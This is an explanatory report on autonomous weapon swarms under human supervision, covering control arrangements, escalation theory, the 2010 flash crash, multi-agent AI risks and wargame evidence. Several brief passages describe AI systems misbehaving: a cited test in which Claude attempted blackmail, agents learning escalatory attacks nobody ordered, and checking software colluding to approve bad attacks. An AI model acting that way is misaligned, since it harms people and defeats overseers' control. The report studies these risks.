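# Many autonomous weapons under human supervision: interoperability, escalation and legal responsibility

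## What it means for one person to supervise many autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces are buying thousands of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, some with this capability and many without it. They want one person or a small team to oversee a whole group of these machines. A supervisor sets the machines' tasks and can step in, but does not steer each one.

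A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a pilot, who may be a continent away, watches the video, picks the target and fires. The Turkish news outlet Anews explains that the person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence, since a sensor and a stored description of the target can be enough.

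Automated defence systems are borderline cases. The Phalanx gun on warships can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without anyone approving the shot, and in that mode it technically meets the definition. But it defends one ship against fast incoming objects, with a crew standing by. A drone that spends an hour searching a valley for anything resembling a rocket launcher will encounter far more situations that its designers did not foresee. The difference is one of degree, but it matters because navies and armies have decades of experience with automated defences and very little with groups of searching drones.

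Officials and experts do not agree on the vocabulary. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" systems, which can lead to dangerous oversights in the field. The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, whose current version took effect in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) describes it as the first major revision since 2012. The directive excludes mines, cyber tools and unarmed vehicles. Read literally, it does not cover an unarmed scout drone even when armed drones act on what the scout finds.

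### Degrees of human control

Suppose a drone has found something that its software classifies as a rocket launcher. Under the tightest arrangement, the drone sends an image to a person and fires only if that person approves, which specialists call having a human "in the loop". A looser arrangement, with the human "on the loop", lets the drone attack unless the person stops it. Under the loosest, nobody approves the attack or can call it off, because the designers provided no communications link or the enemy has cut it. Only the second and third arrangements make the drone an autonomous weapon in the sense used above.

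A supervisor can intervene effectively only if they know that an attack is coming, have a working link and have time to use it. Each of these conditions is harder to meet as the number of weapons grows. The makers of one Chinese system claim that it puts 96 drones under a single operator. If a supervisor spent ten seconds checking a proposed attack by each drone, the last drone would wait sixteen minutes. The obvious way to avoid this delay is to approve one task for the whole group, such as destroying the launchers in a given square of the map. The software then identifies which vehicles are launchers, and the supervisor does not approve each attack. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can supervise effectively at the same time, which has to be determined by experiment.

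US policy does not prescribe any of these arrangements. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of War (the administration's current name for the Defense Department) says in its summary that the directive aims to make failures that could lead to unintended attacks fewer and less harmful. The summary also asks those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to take appropriate care. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft that would put the same standard into law and add a requirement of "ultimate human responsibility". Neither the standard nor the added requirement limits how many weapons one person may oversee.

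### What makes a group a swarm

A swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that share information and adjust to one another to carry out a task as a unit. Several hundred drones flying pre-programmed paths in a light show are not a swarm, because they do not adjust to one another. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, describes a range from formations in which every robot has its own pilot to collectives that organise themselves, and uses "swarm" only for the latter.

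Robotic swarms are modelled on natural ones. Ants find the shortest route to food by following and reinforcing scent trails, although no ant has a map. Engineers hope that simple rules in each machine will likewise produce complicated and adaptable behaviour in the group. Hälterlein argues that a robotic swarm takes on the riskiness of a natural one along with its advantages, because behaviour that arises from many simultaneous interactions is hard to predict from the behaviour of the parts. His argument rests on complexity theory and public, mostly American documents, so it supports concern but provides no measured failure rate.

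A swarm also needs a decision rule to combine its members' readings into one action. If four out of ten drones classify a vehicle as a tank, the swarm holds fire under a rule that requires a majority, but attacks under a rule that requires only one positive reading.

Designers can centralize coordination or spread it across the group. With a central controller, every vehicle reports its position and sensor data to one computer, perhaps in a command truck, which sends back tasks. The controller's software is called an orchestrator if it turns a supervisor's order into tasks for vehicles of different types and makers. Central control gives everyone the same view of the situation, keeps two drones from chasing one target, and lets the supervisor halt the group from one place. But the controller is also a single point of failure that the enemy can jam or destroy, and a vehicle that loses contact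 with it can't receive new tasks or an order to stop.

With distributed coordination, each vehicle carries the same rules and determines its own task from what it senses and what its neighbours transmit. If one drone transmits that it will attack the northern launcher, the others remove that launcher from their target lists. The swarm can continue operating after it loses contact with its supervisor, but the supervisor can then no longer monitor or stop it. If the links between members also fail, the swarm breaks into fragments with different information about the same battle. Two fragments may then attack the same target or, worse, one may attack a vehicle that the other has just identified as an ambulance.

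Many designs mix the two. In all of them, somebody has to choose the lost-link behaviour, which is what a vehicle does when it loses contact with its supervisor: fly home, circle and wait, land, or continue the attack. For an armed vehicle, that choice is made before launch and determines whether the vehicle will attack without supervision if its link is jammed.

### Why armed forces want many machines per person

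Trained operators are scarce. If every drone needs its own pilot, an army can fly only as many drones at once as it has pilots on shift, however many drones it has. Hosford (2026), in *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, sees this shortage as a motive for China to use artificial intelligence in drone swarms, which would let its military deploy more aircraft without more people or training than now, and perhaps with less of both.

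Jamming is another reason to make drones more autonomous. A drone that needs constant steering is useless once the enemy blocks its radio link, so Russian and Ukrainian engineers are trying to shift more of the work onto the drone itself. Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian government adviser now at a Washington think tank, describes the use of artificial intelligence in drones as part of the two sides' continuing race over radio communications. She cautions in Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* that technology for flying with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise.

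A commander can also afford to lose cheap vehicles, and can send so many that the defender runs out of interceptors. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants a "high-low mix" of sophisticated weapons and large numbers of inexpensive autonomous ones, according to Navy Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

These motives pull against the idea of supervision. Armed forces want autonomy partly because links fail, and a supervisor without a link supervises nothing.

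### The present scale in the United States and China

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer meant to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the US military. The target date for establishing it is 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Until then an interim effort, Project Agincourt, is to prepare for the command and test a faster way of buying equipment, with operators, engineers and companies working together.

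Hegseth promised the command "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those of the Army or Navy. *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026) quotes the founding memorandum, which lists manpower, a budget, the authority to buy equipment, and separate career paths for officers and enlisted personnel. The new command would support the existing regional commands. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service is also to set up its own component command. Navy Times reports that Hegseth intends to test systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat. Some faults in how machines interact could therefore first be discovered in a war.

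Much of this is still a plan. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as a concept. The president can create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and its budget and buying powers may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted its own version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with a separate budget line and authority to run operational tests, but weaker buying powers. In late November 2026 the leaders of the House and Senate committees were still negotiating the defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

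The Pentagon office that runs Project Agincourt delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 uncrewed surface and underwater vessels to US forces in and around the Middle East in 2026, according to Pentagon figures in ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). More manufacturers are also joining, including a Utah start-up that, Defense Daily reports, won an award to build 5,000 drones by finishing fourth in a single Pentagon competition. Delivery counts do not show how many of these weapons choose their own targets or how many one person oversees.

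China's closest counterpart is Atlas, a swarm system from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) that state television showed in March 2026. According to *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026), a summary of the Chinese coverage by the Azerbaijani agency Report, a launch vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds, and a single operator in a command vehicle can control up to 96. In the televised test, the system reportedly picked out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets on its own and sent drones to strike. NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200 Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator* reports that a Chinese military university has claimed a higher ratio, with one soldier controlling more than 200 drones.

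CETC's engineers have also said on state television that the drones can finish a mission together with "zero signal" and without human control. If so, Atlas drones carry on with the mission when they lose their link to the operator. Hosford, writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, gives the company's claims some credence because Chinese civilian firms make similar claims, but this is weak support because those firms are also describing their own technology. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* points out that everything public about Atlas comes from state media and experts tied to the state, and has not been independently checked. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that CETC's own research institute warned that hundreds of drones in the air together can look impressive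 without being effective in combat.

### Three risks, and the evidence on them

Interoperability is the ability of systems from different makers, services or countries to exchange data, interpret it the same way and act on it together. It can fail even when the data arrives intact, for example if one company's drone marks a truck as "suspected hostile" and another company's drone treats the mark as clearance to attack. If the truck belongs to an ally, the result is friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Preventing such errors is the job of the integrator, the company or agency responsible for making separately built components work as one system.

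A conflict may also widen without anyone intending it. Accidental escalation starts with an unintended act. For example, a drone malfunctions, crosses a border and hits a radar station, and the neighbouring state strikes back. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that the other side takes as more hostile than it was meant to be, as when one state sends a swarm to watch a border and its neighbour mistakes it for the start of an attack. The extreme case is a flash war, a hypothetical conflict in which automated systems escalate against each other faster than people can intervene.

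Finally, it may be unclear who is responsible when harm occurs. The law provides for three kinds of responsibility. A state may owe reparation if its swarm unlawfully strikes a hospital. An individual may face trial for a war crime, for instance a commander who orders an attack knowing that the software cannot tell ambulances from army trucks. A company may have to pay damages if a defect in its software causes a drone to attack the soldiers who launched it. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes wrongful harm and no person meets the conditions for being held responsible. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check the legality of new weapons before using them, a process known as weapons review. States have not yet agreed on binding rules specific to autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the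 UN treaty under which they discuss the subject and make decisions by consensus.

Direct evidence on large groups of autonomous weapons is scarce, and most of the available evidence comes from simpler automated systems or simulations. Theory can show how two sets of automated responses might reinforce each other, and wargames show what players choose under pressure, but neither is enough to estimate how often a real crisis would develop that way. Experiments on supervision measure what people can handle, usually with simulated vehicles and no enemy. In field trials, real machines exchange real data, but the organisers control the conditions. Accident reports describe actual deaths in detail, though the systems involved, mostly air defences, were far less autonomous than a swarm. Reports from current wars are the most relevant, but outsiders can seldom establish how much a person decided in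 a given attack. Legal analysis, court rulings, contracts and state policy show who should be held responsible and who has been, largely in disputes over older equipment.

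## Theory: how interacting weapons could escalate a conflict

No publicly known war has started or spread because two automated forces reacted to each other. The argument that this could happen is based on reasoning about how weapons fail, on accidents in other industries, and on a stock-market crash in which trading programs helped drive prices down within minutes.

### How much harm a faulty weapon can do

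In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016), an analyst at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, asks what happens when a usually reliable autonomous weapon fails. He uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon can do before a person corrects it. That depends on how destructive each attack is, how quickly the attacks follow one another, how much ammunition the weapon carries and how far it can travel. It also depends on how long a person takes to notice the fault, understand it and step in.

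As a hypothetical example, if a faulty drone wrongly attacks a vehicle every two minutes and its supervisor needs ten minutes to stop it, it will carry out five wrongful attacks. Twenty drones running the same faulty software would carry out a hundred in the same ten minutes.

Scharre compares three weapons that hunt radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew fires it at a radar they have already chosen. The Harpy, a single-use drone, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dive onto any radar it finds. A reusable drone, which was hypothetical when Scharre wrote, might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and strike several radars. If all three had a fault that made them mistake friendly equipment for enemy radars, the missile could only hit something close to its intended target, and a crew that saw the mistake would fire no more of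 them. The Harpy would have far more time to find a wrong target, but could destroy only one. The reusable drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

The reusable drone also changes how a war might start. Because a Harpy cannot return, launching one is already a decision to use force. A reusable drone can patrol a tense border before anyone has fired, and a government that lets it choose its own targets there may be leaving the decision to begin hostilities to the drone. This could happen without a malfunction if the drone correctly identified an enemy radar and destroyed it when its government wanted no shots fired.

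### One flaw in a thousand machines

When many weapons are in use, even rare errors become likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 weapons has a 0.1 percent chance of making a wrongful attack during an operation. If the errors are independent, meaning that one weapon's error does not change the chance of another's, the chance that no weapon errs is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 63 percent. There would be an average of one wrongful attack per operation, and ten or more would occur in fewer than one operation in a million.

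Weapons that run the same software do not make mistakes independently. Scharre points out that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make the same mistake, whereas identical machines can. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, the onboard computers of all eight shut down as the planes crossed the international date line. The line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

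In the extreme case, all 1,000 weapons share one flaw, and each operation has a 0.1 percent chance of triggering it. The chance of any wrongful attack is then 0.1 percent, compared with 63 percent if each weapon independently had a 0.1 percent chance of failing. The average is still one wrongful attack per operation, because all 1,000 weapons attack wrongly when the flaw is triggered. A neighbouring state might accept an apology for one stray strike, but it would probably interpret a thousand as an offensive.

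A real force would fall somewhere between these extremes. Shared flaws are also hard to find in advance. A flaw that appears in one operation in a thousand has about a 61 percent chance of not appearing in 500 realistic trials. Having the drones check each other does not help much, because requiring a majority to agree filters out independent errors but not an error that most of the drones make together.

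Better engineering reduces the number of flaws but does not eliminate them. Scharre cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code across the software industry, and 0.1 to 0.5 after rigorous testing in some cases. Even at 0.1 errors per 1,000 lines, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines of code would contain at least 2,000 errors. Most would presumably be harmless, but nobody could know beforehand which combinations of errors would cause harm.

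### Are serious accidents inevitable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents come from the way a system fits together, and that no single part or person is to blame. He focused on systems that are complex, so their parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled, so one failure quickly causes the next. He thought serious accidents in such systems were rare but bound to happen eventually.

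Scharre retells Perrow's main example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a necessary valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have revealed it. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened as designed and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the stuck one. They had full authority to intervene throughout but didn't correctly understand what was going wrong, and a supervisor watching a hundred drones misbehave could be in the same position.

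Perrow also argued that an organisation running such a system can't easily give people on the spot the freedom to improvise, which they need because the system is complex, while also having them follow rehearsed procedures under central command, which they need to do because it is tightly coupled. Swarm designers face the same conflict when they choose between central and distributed coordination.

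Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, disputed Perrow's pessimism. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as US aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run complex and dangerous operations every day with few disasters. They attributed this record to constant training, backup systems, close attention to small errors, and letting the person nearest a problem act on it whatever their rank. On this view, a well-run force could operate swarms safely even though the technology is complex and fast.

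The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found more close calls than the optimists would have expected, and judged that the record fit Perrow's theory better. But Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. "Inevitable over a long enough period" could mean once a year or once in five centuries. Accident rates can also fall a lot without a system becoming any simpler, as they have in commercial aviation.

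The Berkeley findings are hard to apply to swarms. A carrier crew becomes reliable by repeating much the same operation thousands of times, with equipment that changes slowly. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, instead expects rivals to keep replacing their autonomous weapons, so lessons from an encounter between two older systems may not apply to their successors. In war, an enemy will also jam the links, send false data and look for predictable reactions to exploit, which neither Perrow's power plant nor air traffic control has to face.

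Scharre gives a Cold War example of a person preventing escalation. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, and he reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He was right, as the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, and another officer might have done so. But Petrov had a few minutes to doubt the computer, whereas an automated response would have carried out whatever its designers had decided years earlier.

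### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs are the best-documented case of automated systems from competing organisations interacting at high speed. Staff of the two US agencies that regulate trading in shares and futures jointly investigated the stock market crash of May 6, 2010. According to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the main share indices were already down more than 4 percent from the previous day's close when they fell a further 5 to 6 percent within minutes.

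*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of events. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program designed to sell a quantity equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly this completed the order.

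High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales along with other buyers. But these traders seldom hold what they buy for long, and each resale adds to trading volume. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling more, according to CNNMoney's (2010) summary of the official findings. In a hypothetical example, if the market trades 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If traders then resell the same contracts to one another until volume reaches 200,000, the program sells 18,000, even though no new buyers have appeared.

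By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contracts trade, paused trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling, partly because small investors had left standing orders to sell if the price dropped. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices 60 percent or more away from those of 2:40. By 3:08 the futures had nearly returned to their level before the plunge. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, a temporary loss that CNNMoney equated with $1 trillion of market value.

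Kirilenko and colleagues examined transaction records for that day and the three days before it, and found that high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had earlier in the week. Those traders and the other short-term dealers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. So the crash did not require the high-frequency programs to malfunction or change their behaviour. An earlier version of the study supplied part of the official report's analysis, so the two are not independent evidence.

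The cause remains disputed. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator called him "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders that contributed to the crash. Scharre concludes that several causes probably combined, and that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

### From flash crash to flash war

Scharre warned in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that greater autonomy in weapons could produce a "flash war", the military counterpart of a stock-market flash crash.

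The comparison is good because rival armies, like trading firms, keep their software secret, so neither can test its own system against the other's. Each might examine its swarm thoroughly, find no fault, and still be surprised by what the two do together. Leys adds that a commander may not even know when their own weapons will fire first, because the weapons could malfunction or their software could have settled on a pre-emptive strategy that no human planner had considered. He gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best player of the board game Go in 2017. When it played against itself, it developed strategies that experts found utterly foreign.

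The London trader may have misled other firms' programs, and an enemy could mislead a swarm in a similar way. An enemy who learns that the swarm always responds to a radar signal by attacking can place a transmitter beside a third country's troops to draw an attack on them. Making the swarm less predictable to the enemy also makes it less predictable to its owner, and Leys doubts that this can be avoided.

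Other parts of the comparison fail. The exchange could stop trading in the E-mini because every trade passed through its computers and every trader had accepted its rules. Enemies at war have no shared authority that can stop the fighting, although governments could try to agree on automatic pauses in advance. Exchanges also cancelled many of the worst trades afterwards, and prices recovered within the hour, whereas a missile strike can't be undone and the soldiers it kills give their side a reason to strike back.

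Weapons have physical limits that could slow or stop an escalation. A trading program only has to send a message, whereas a drone travelling at 100 kilometres an hour takes more than a minute to cover two kilometres. Jamming, cyberattacks and launch orders could approach the speed of trading, but most physical attacks could not. Weapons also run out, whereas trading programs can keep selling the same contract back and forth. The crash is therefore good evidence that sound programs can produce a harmful result together, but much weaker evidence about how fast or how far a war would spread.

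### A simple model of reaction

Between the world wars the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with a pair of equations. In his model, a country adds to its weapons in response to its rival's weapons and to old grievances, and cuts back because of the cost. If x and y are the two countries' armaments, then:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other, a and b measure the restraining effect of cost, and g and h stand for grievances. The race runs out of control if the reactions outweigh the restraints, that is, if kl is greater than ab.

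A simpler version of the same idea can describe two swarms. Suppose each side answers the other's last action with one that is r times as intense, and a new action follows every two seconds. After a minute there have been 30 steps, and the intensity is r³⁰ times its starting level. If r is 1.2, each reply is a fifth stronger than the action before it, and the intensity after a minute is about 237 times its starting level. If r is 0.9, the intensity falls to about 4 percent of that level. These values are illustrative and describe no real weapon.

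The exchange grows or dies out depending on the reaction factor, and its speed determines whether people have time to intervene. With a reaction factor of 1.2, a supervisor who halts the exchange after 20 seconds stops it at about six times its original intensity. If each step took two hours instead of two seconds, the same 237-fold growth would take two and a half days, giving the two governments time to talk.

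The two sides may react differently. If one responds with a factor of 1.5 and the other with 0.7, each full exchange multiplies the intensity by 1.05, and the intensity roughly doubles in a minute. If the more cautious side lowers its factor to 0.6, each exchange multiplies the intensity by 0.9, and it falls to about a fifth in the same time. One side's restraint can therefore de-escalate an exchange even if the other side's weapons respond with greater force. But neither side knows the other's factor, so neither can tell beforehand whether its own caution is enough.

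Supplies limit how far the exchange can grow. Suppose each side has 200 single-use drones, and intensity is the number it launches at each step, starting with one. With a factor of 1.2, both sides run out in less than 50 seconds, well before intensity reaches the 237-fold level. That would end the exchange between the machines, but both governments would have no drones left and would have to explain a great deal of damage.

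False alarms can sustain an exchange even when both sides show restraint. If each side's reaction factor is 0.9 but errors add one unit of intensity at every step, the exchange settles at ten units instead of dying out. The model assumes that the factor stays constant and that nobody reconsiders. Richardson said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. This is a serious weakness in a model of governments but a smaller one in a model of machines that follow fixed rules.

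### Crisis stability and interacting AI agents

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer consider how such interactions could play out in a crisis between states. A crisis is stable if neither side expects to gain by striking first. They imagine two swarms watching each other at close range, each able to destroy much of the other in a surprise attack. Waiting becomes dangerous, so both sides have a reason to automate a fast response. A misread movement or a software error could then start the fighting. Altmann and Sauer also worry about arms races, because no state will want the slower swarm, and about conventional swarms that threaten an opponent's nuclear forces.

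On their argument, the reaction factor might be above 1 because a side that expects to lose its swarm if it hesitates will program a strong reply to an ambiguous signal. It is unclear how often real crises would look like this. Two swarms hovering within range of each other is close to the worst case, and states could keep them further apart.

More recent work considers AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without detailed instructions. Three researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warn that agents that behave acceptably alone may not when they interact. In their clearest military example, one state uses an agent to break into networks and another uses one to defend them. The attacking agent learns that aggression gets it in faster, and the defending agent learns that striking back protects the network better than waiting. Each agent improves at its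 assigned task, but together they produce escalating cyberattacks that neither government ordered.

This mechanism differs from Richardson's because the agents learn their reactions. In effect, the factor can rise during the conflict, so a value measured in testing might no longer hold. SIPRI points out that companies mostly evaluate their own agents and no framework exists for testing different companies' agents together. Rival militaries have even less reason to arrange such tests.

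The essay's evidence does not fully support its scenarios. It cites a test in which Anthropic's model Claude attempted blackmail, but that test shows one agent behaving badly, not how two agents would interact. It also says that the 2010 crash cost about $1 trillion, although most of that value was recovered the same afternoon.

In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funded the SIPRI essay, published a longer analysis by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. It divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as when two allied swarms each leave a target to the other. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to find an outcome that both would prefer to fighting, as in a flash war. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people need them to compete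 or check one another. For example, software meant to veto a swarm's bad attacks could learn to approve them. A remedy for one kind of failure may not work for another. Better communication would help allied swarms coordinate, but it would do little for enemies with good reason to deceive each other.

### Could autonomous weapons make escalation less likely?

The opposing argument is that better information and expendable machines reduce the pressure to escalate. A frightened crew may fire at an approaching aircraft because waiting could get them killed. A drone has no crew on board, so its owner can program it to wait and take a closer look, even at the risk of losing it. Drones that watch a border all day may also show a commander that a supposed invasion is one lost patrol. In the reaction model, both effects would lower the factor.

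There is some evidence that leaders may respond with more restraint to the loss of a machine than to the loss of lives. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved retaliatory strikes and then called them off. He said publicly that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The case involved a single remotely operated drone and a decision that took hours, so it doesn't show how two swarms would react to each other.

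States may also take more risks with machines they are willing to lose. Leys notes that commanders can send machines where they would not send people, and Scharre expects that states might prefer them for patrols in dangerous areas during a crisis. That would put more armed machines close to the other side's forces when tensions are already high. The other side may also be more willing to shoot at them, since doing so would kill nobody. But if a drone destroys a crewed radar station, the deaths are as much a reason to retaliate as if a pilot had caused them.

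The argument that better information calms a crisis has a similar limit. A clear picture of the border helps only if someone has time to look at it before the weapons respond. If the software acts on the data directly, the outcome depends on how its designers programmed it to handle ambiguous data. A cautious setting would support the optimists' argument, but a commander who fears losing the whole swarm to a first strike has a reason to choose a more aggressive one. Theory cannot predict which setting commanders would choose, though wargames can at least show what players do under similar pressure.

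## Wargames and experiments: how people and language models escalate

In a wargame, players take the parts of commanders or governments, read about a crisis and decide what to do. They know that nobody will die, and one person's temperament can change the result. But wargames produce actual decisions, which theorists have to assume. Some researchers randomly assign players to different versions of the same crisis, as in medical trials. If the groups behave differently, the cause is either the change in the crisis or chance, and researchers can calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference that large.

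Since about 2023, researchers have also run wargames in which language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make all the decisions.

### Players who decided how much autonomy to allow

The American research organisation RAND ran a wargame involving AI and autonomous systems, and published the findings in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players could set their systems to different levels of autonomy. The systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation.

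A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A government wants to deter a neighbour's navy from coming close, so it sets its patrol drones to return fire automatically. A captain from the neighbouring country fires a warning shot, and the drones sink his ship before either government knows about the shot. Neither the captain nor the government that deployed the drones meant to start a fight, but the neighbour now has a reason to retaliate for the crew's deaths.

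RAND's players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. Presumably a government that lets its weapons act on their own makes it harder for itself to back down, and wants its opponent to realise this. So a commander may have a political reason to allow more autonomy, as well as the fear of losing a swarm to a first strike. But a software setting is a poor signal because, unlike a fleet leaving port, an opponent can't see whether drones need permission to fire.

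Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, used survey experiments to study a more extreme version of this tactic. They asked British members of parliament and members of the public about a crisis in which Russia threatens Estonia. The results suggest that a nuclear threat is more credible when backed by an automated system, because the leader has given up some control over whether to carry it out. If so, governments have an incentive to make their own weapons harder to stop. However, the respondents were considering a hypothetical nuclear threat. A threat to switch a drone swarm to autonomous mode would be less frightening and harder to verify.

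RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially those meant to calm a crisis. That is a judgement about future systems, and RAND calls the whole study exploratory. One wargame can show that fast machines and cautious intentions can produce escalation, but not how often they would.

### Losing a drone instead of a crew

RAND also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. One possible reason is that shooting down a crewed aircraft invites a stronger response. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in wargames where some players lost a crewed aircraft and others lost a drone. Those who lost a drone escalated less, which fits President Trump's restraint after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019.

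This is some of the best evidence that uncrewed weapons could make crises safer, but it applies only when people, rather than a swarm's software, choose the response. It is also unclear whether a government that reacts mildly to losing one drone would react the same way to losing two hundred in an afternoon.

### Players who did not know how much AI their rival used

*Algorithmic Stability* reports on two games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They represented Green State, a nuclear power with a small ally, Orange State. Green's nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, had a maritime dispute with Orange.

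CSIS randomly assigned the players to two rooms and gave everyone the same briefing on the crisis, the military balance and Green's objectives. The only difference was that players in one room received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capability, while those in the other were told it was unknown. Nobody told the players that CSIS had scripted Purple's moves and that Purple would escalate whatever they did.

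In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, which CSIS had graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were. The informed and uninformed players did not differ to a statistically significant degree in the kinds of response they chose or in how escalatory those responses were on average. The informed players chose the mildest options more often, though, 10 times against 4. The uninformed players chose more level 3 options, 23 against 14, which CSIS interprets as an attempt to probe what Purple could do.

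In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Twenty missiles got through, killing as many as 20 of Orange's personnel and four military advisers from Green. In the third round, Purple struck Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and main bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Players had to choose a military response and which part of Purple's military network to hit, such as its sensors, communications or weapons. The informed and uninformed players did not differ significantly in their choice of targets or in how likely they thought a nuclear response was.

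They did differ in how hard they hit back in the third round. The informed players chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. The uninformed players chose a stronger conventional attack, arguing that a decisive blow would end the crisis sooner.

The discussions explain some of these choices. Several informed players wanted to attack the systems that supported Purple's decisions, to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Some of the uninformed players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working with outdated information and giving worse advice. Jamming a swarm could likewise leave it working with outdated information.

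The CSIS games are too small to support its broad conclusion that AI does not pose risks on its own and that the danger lies more in how people use it during a crisis. If about half the players were in each room, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference in a yes-or-no choice only if the rooms differed by at least roughly 50 percentage points, such as 25 percent against 75 percent. The games could miss a smaller effect that could matter a great deal in a real crisis.

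The one significant difference also needs caution, because CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the two rooms. Even if knowledge of Purple's AI had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would have about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. CSIS calls for more players, including more from outside the United States.

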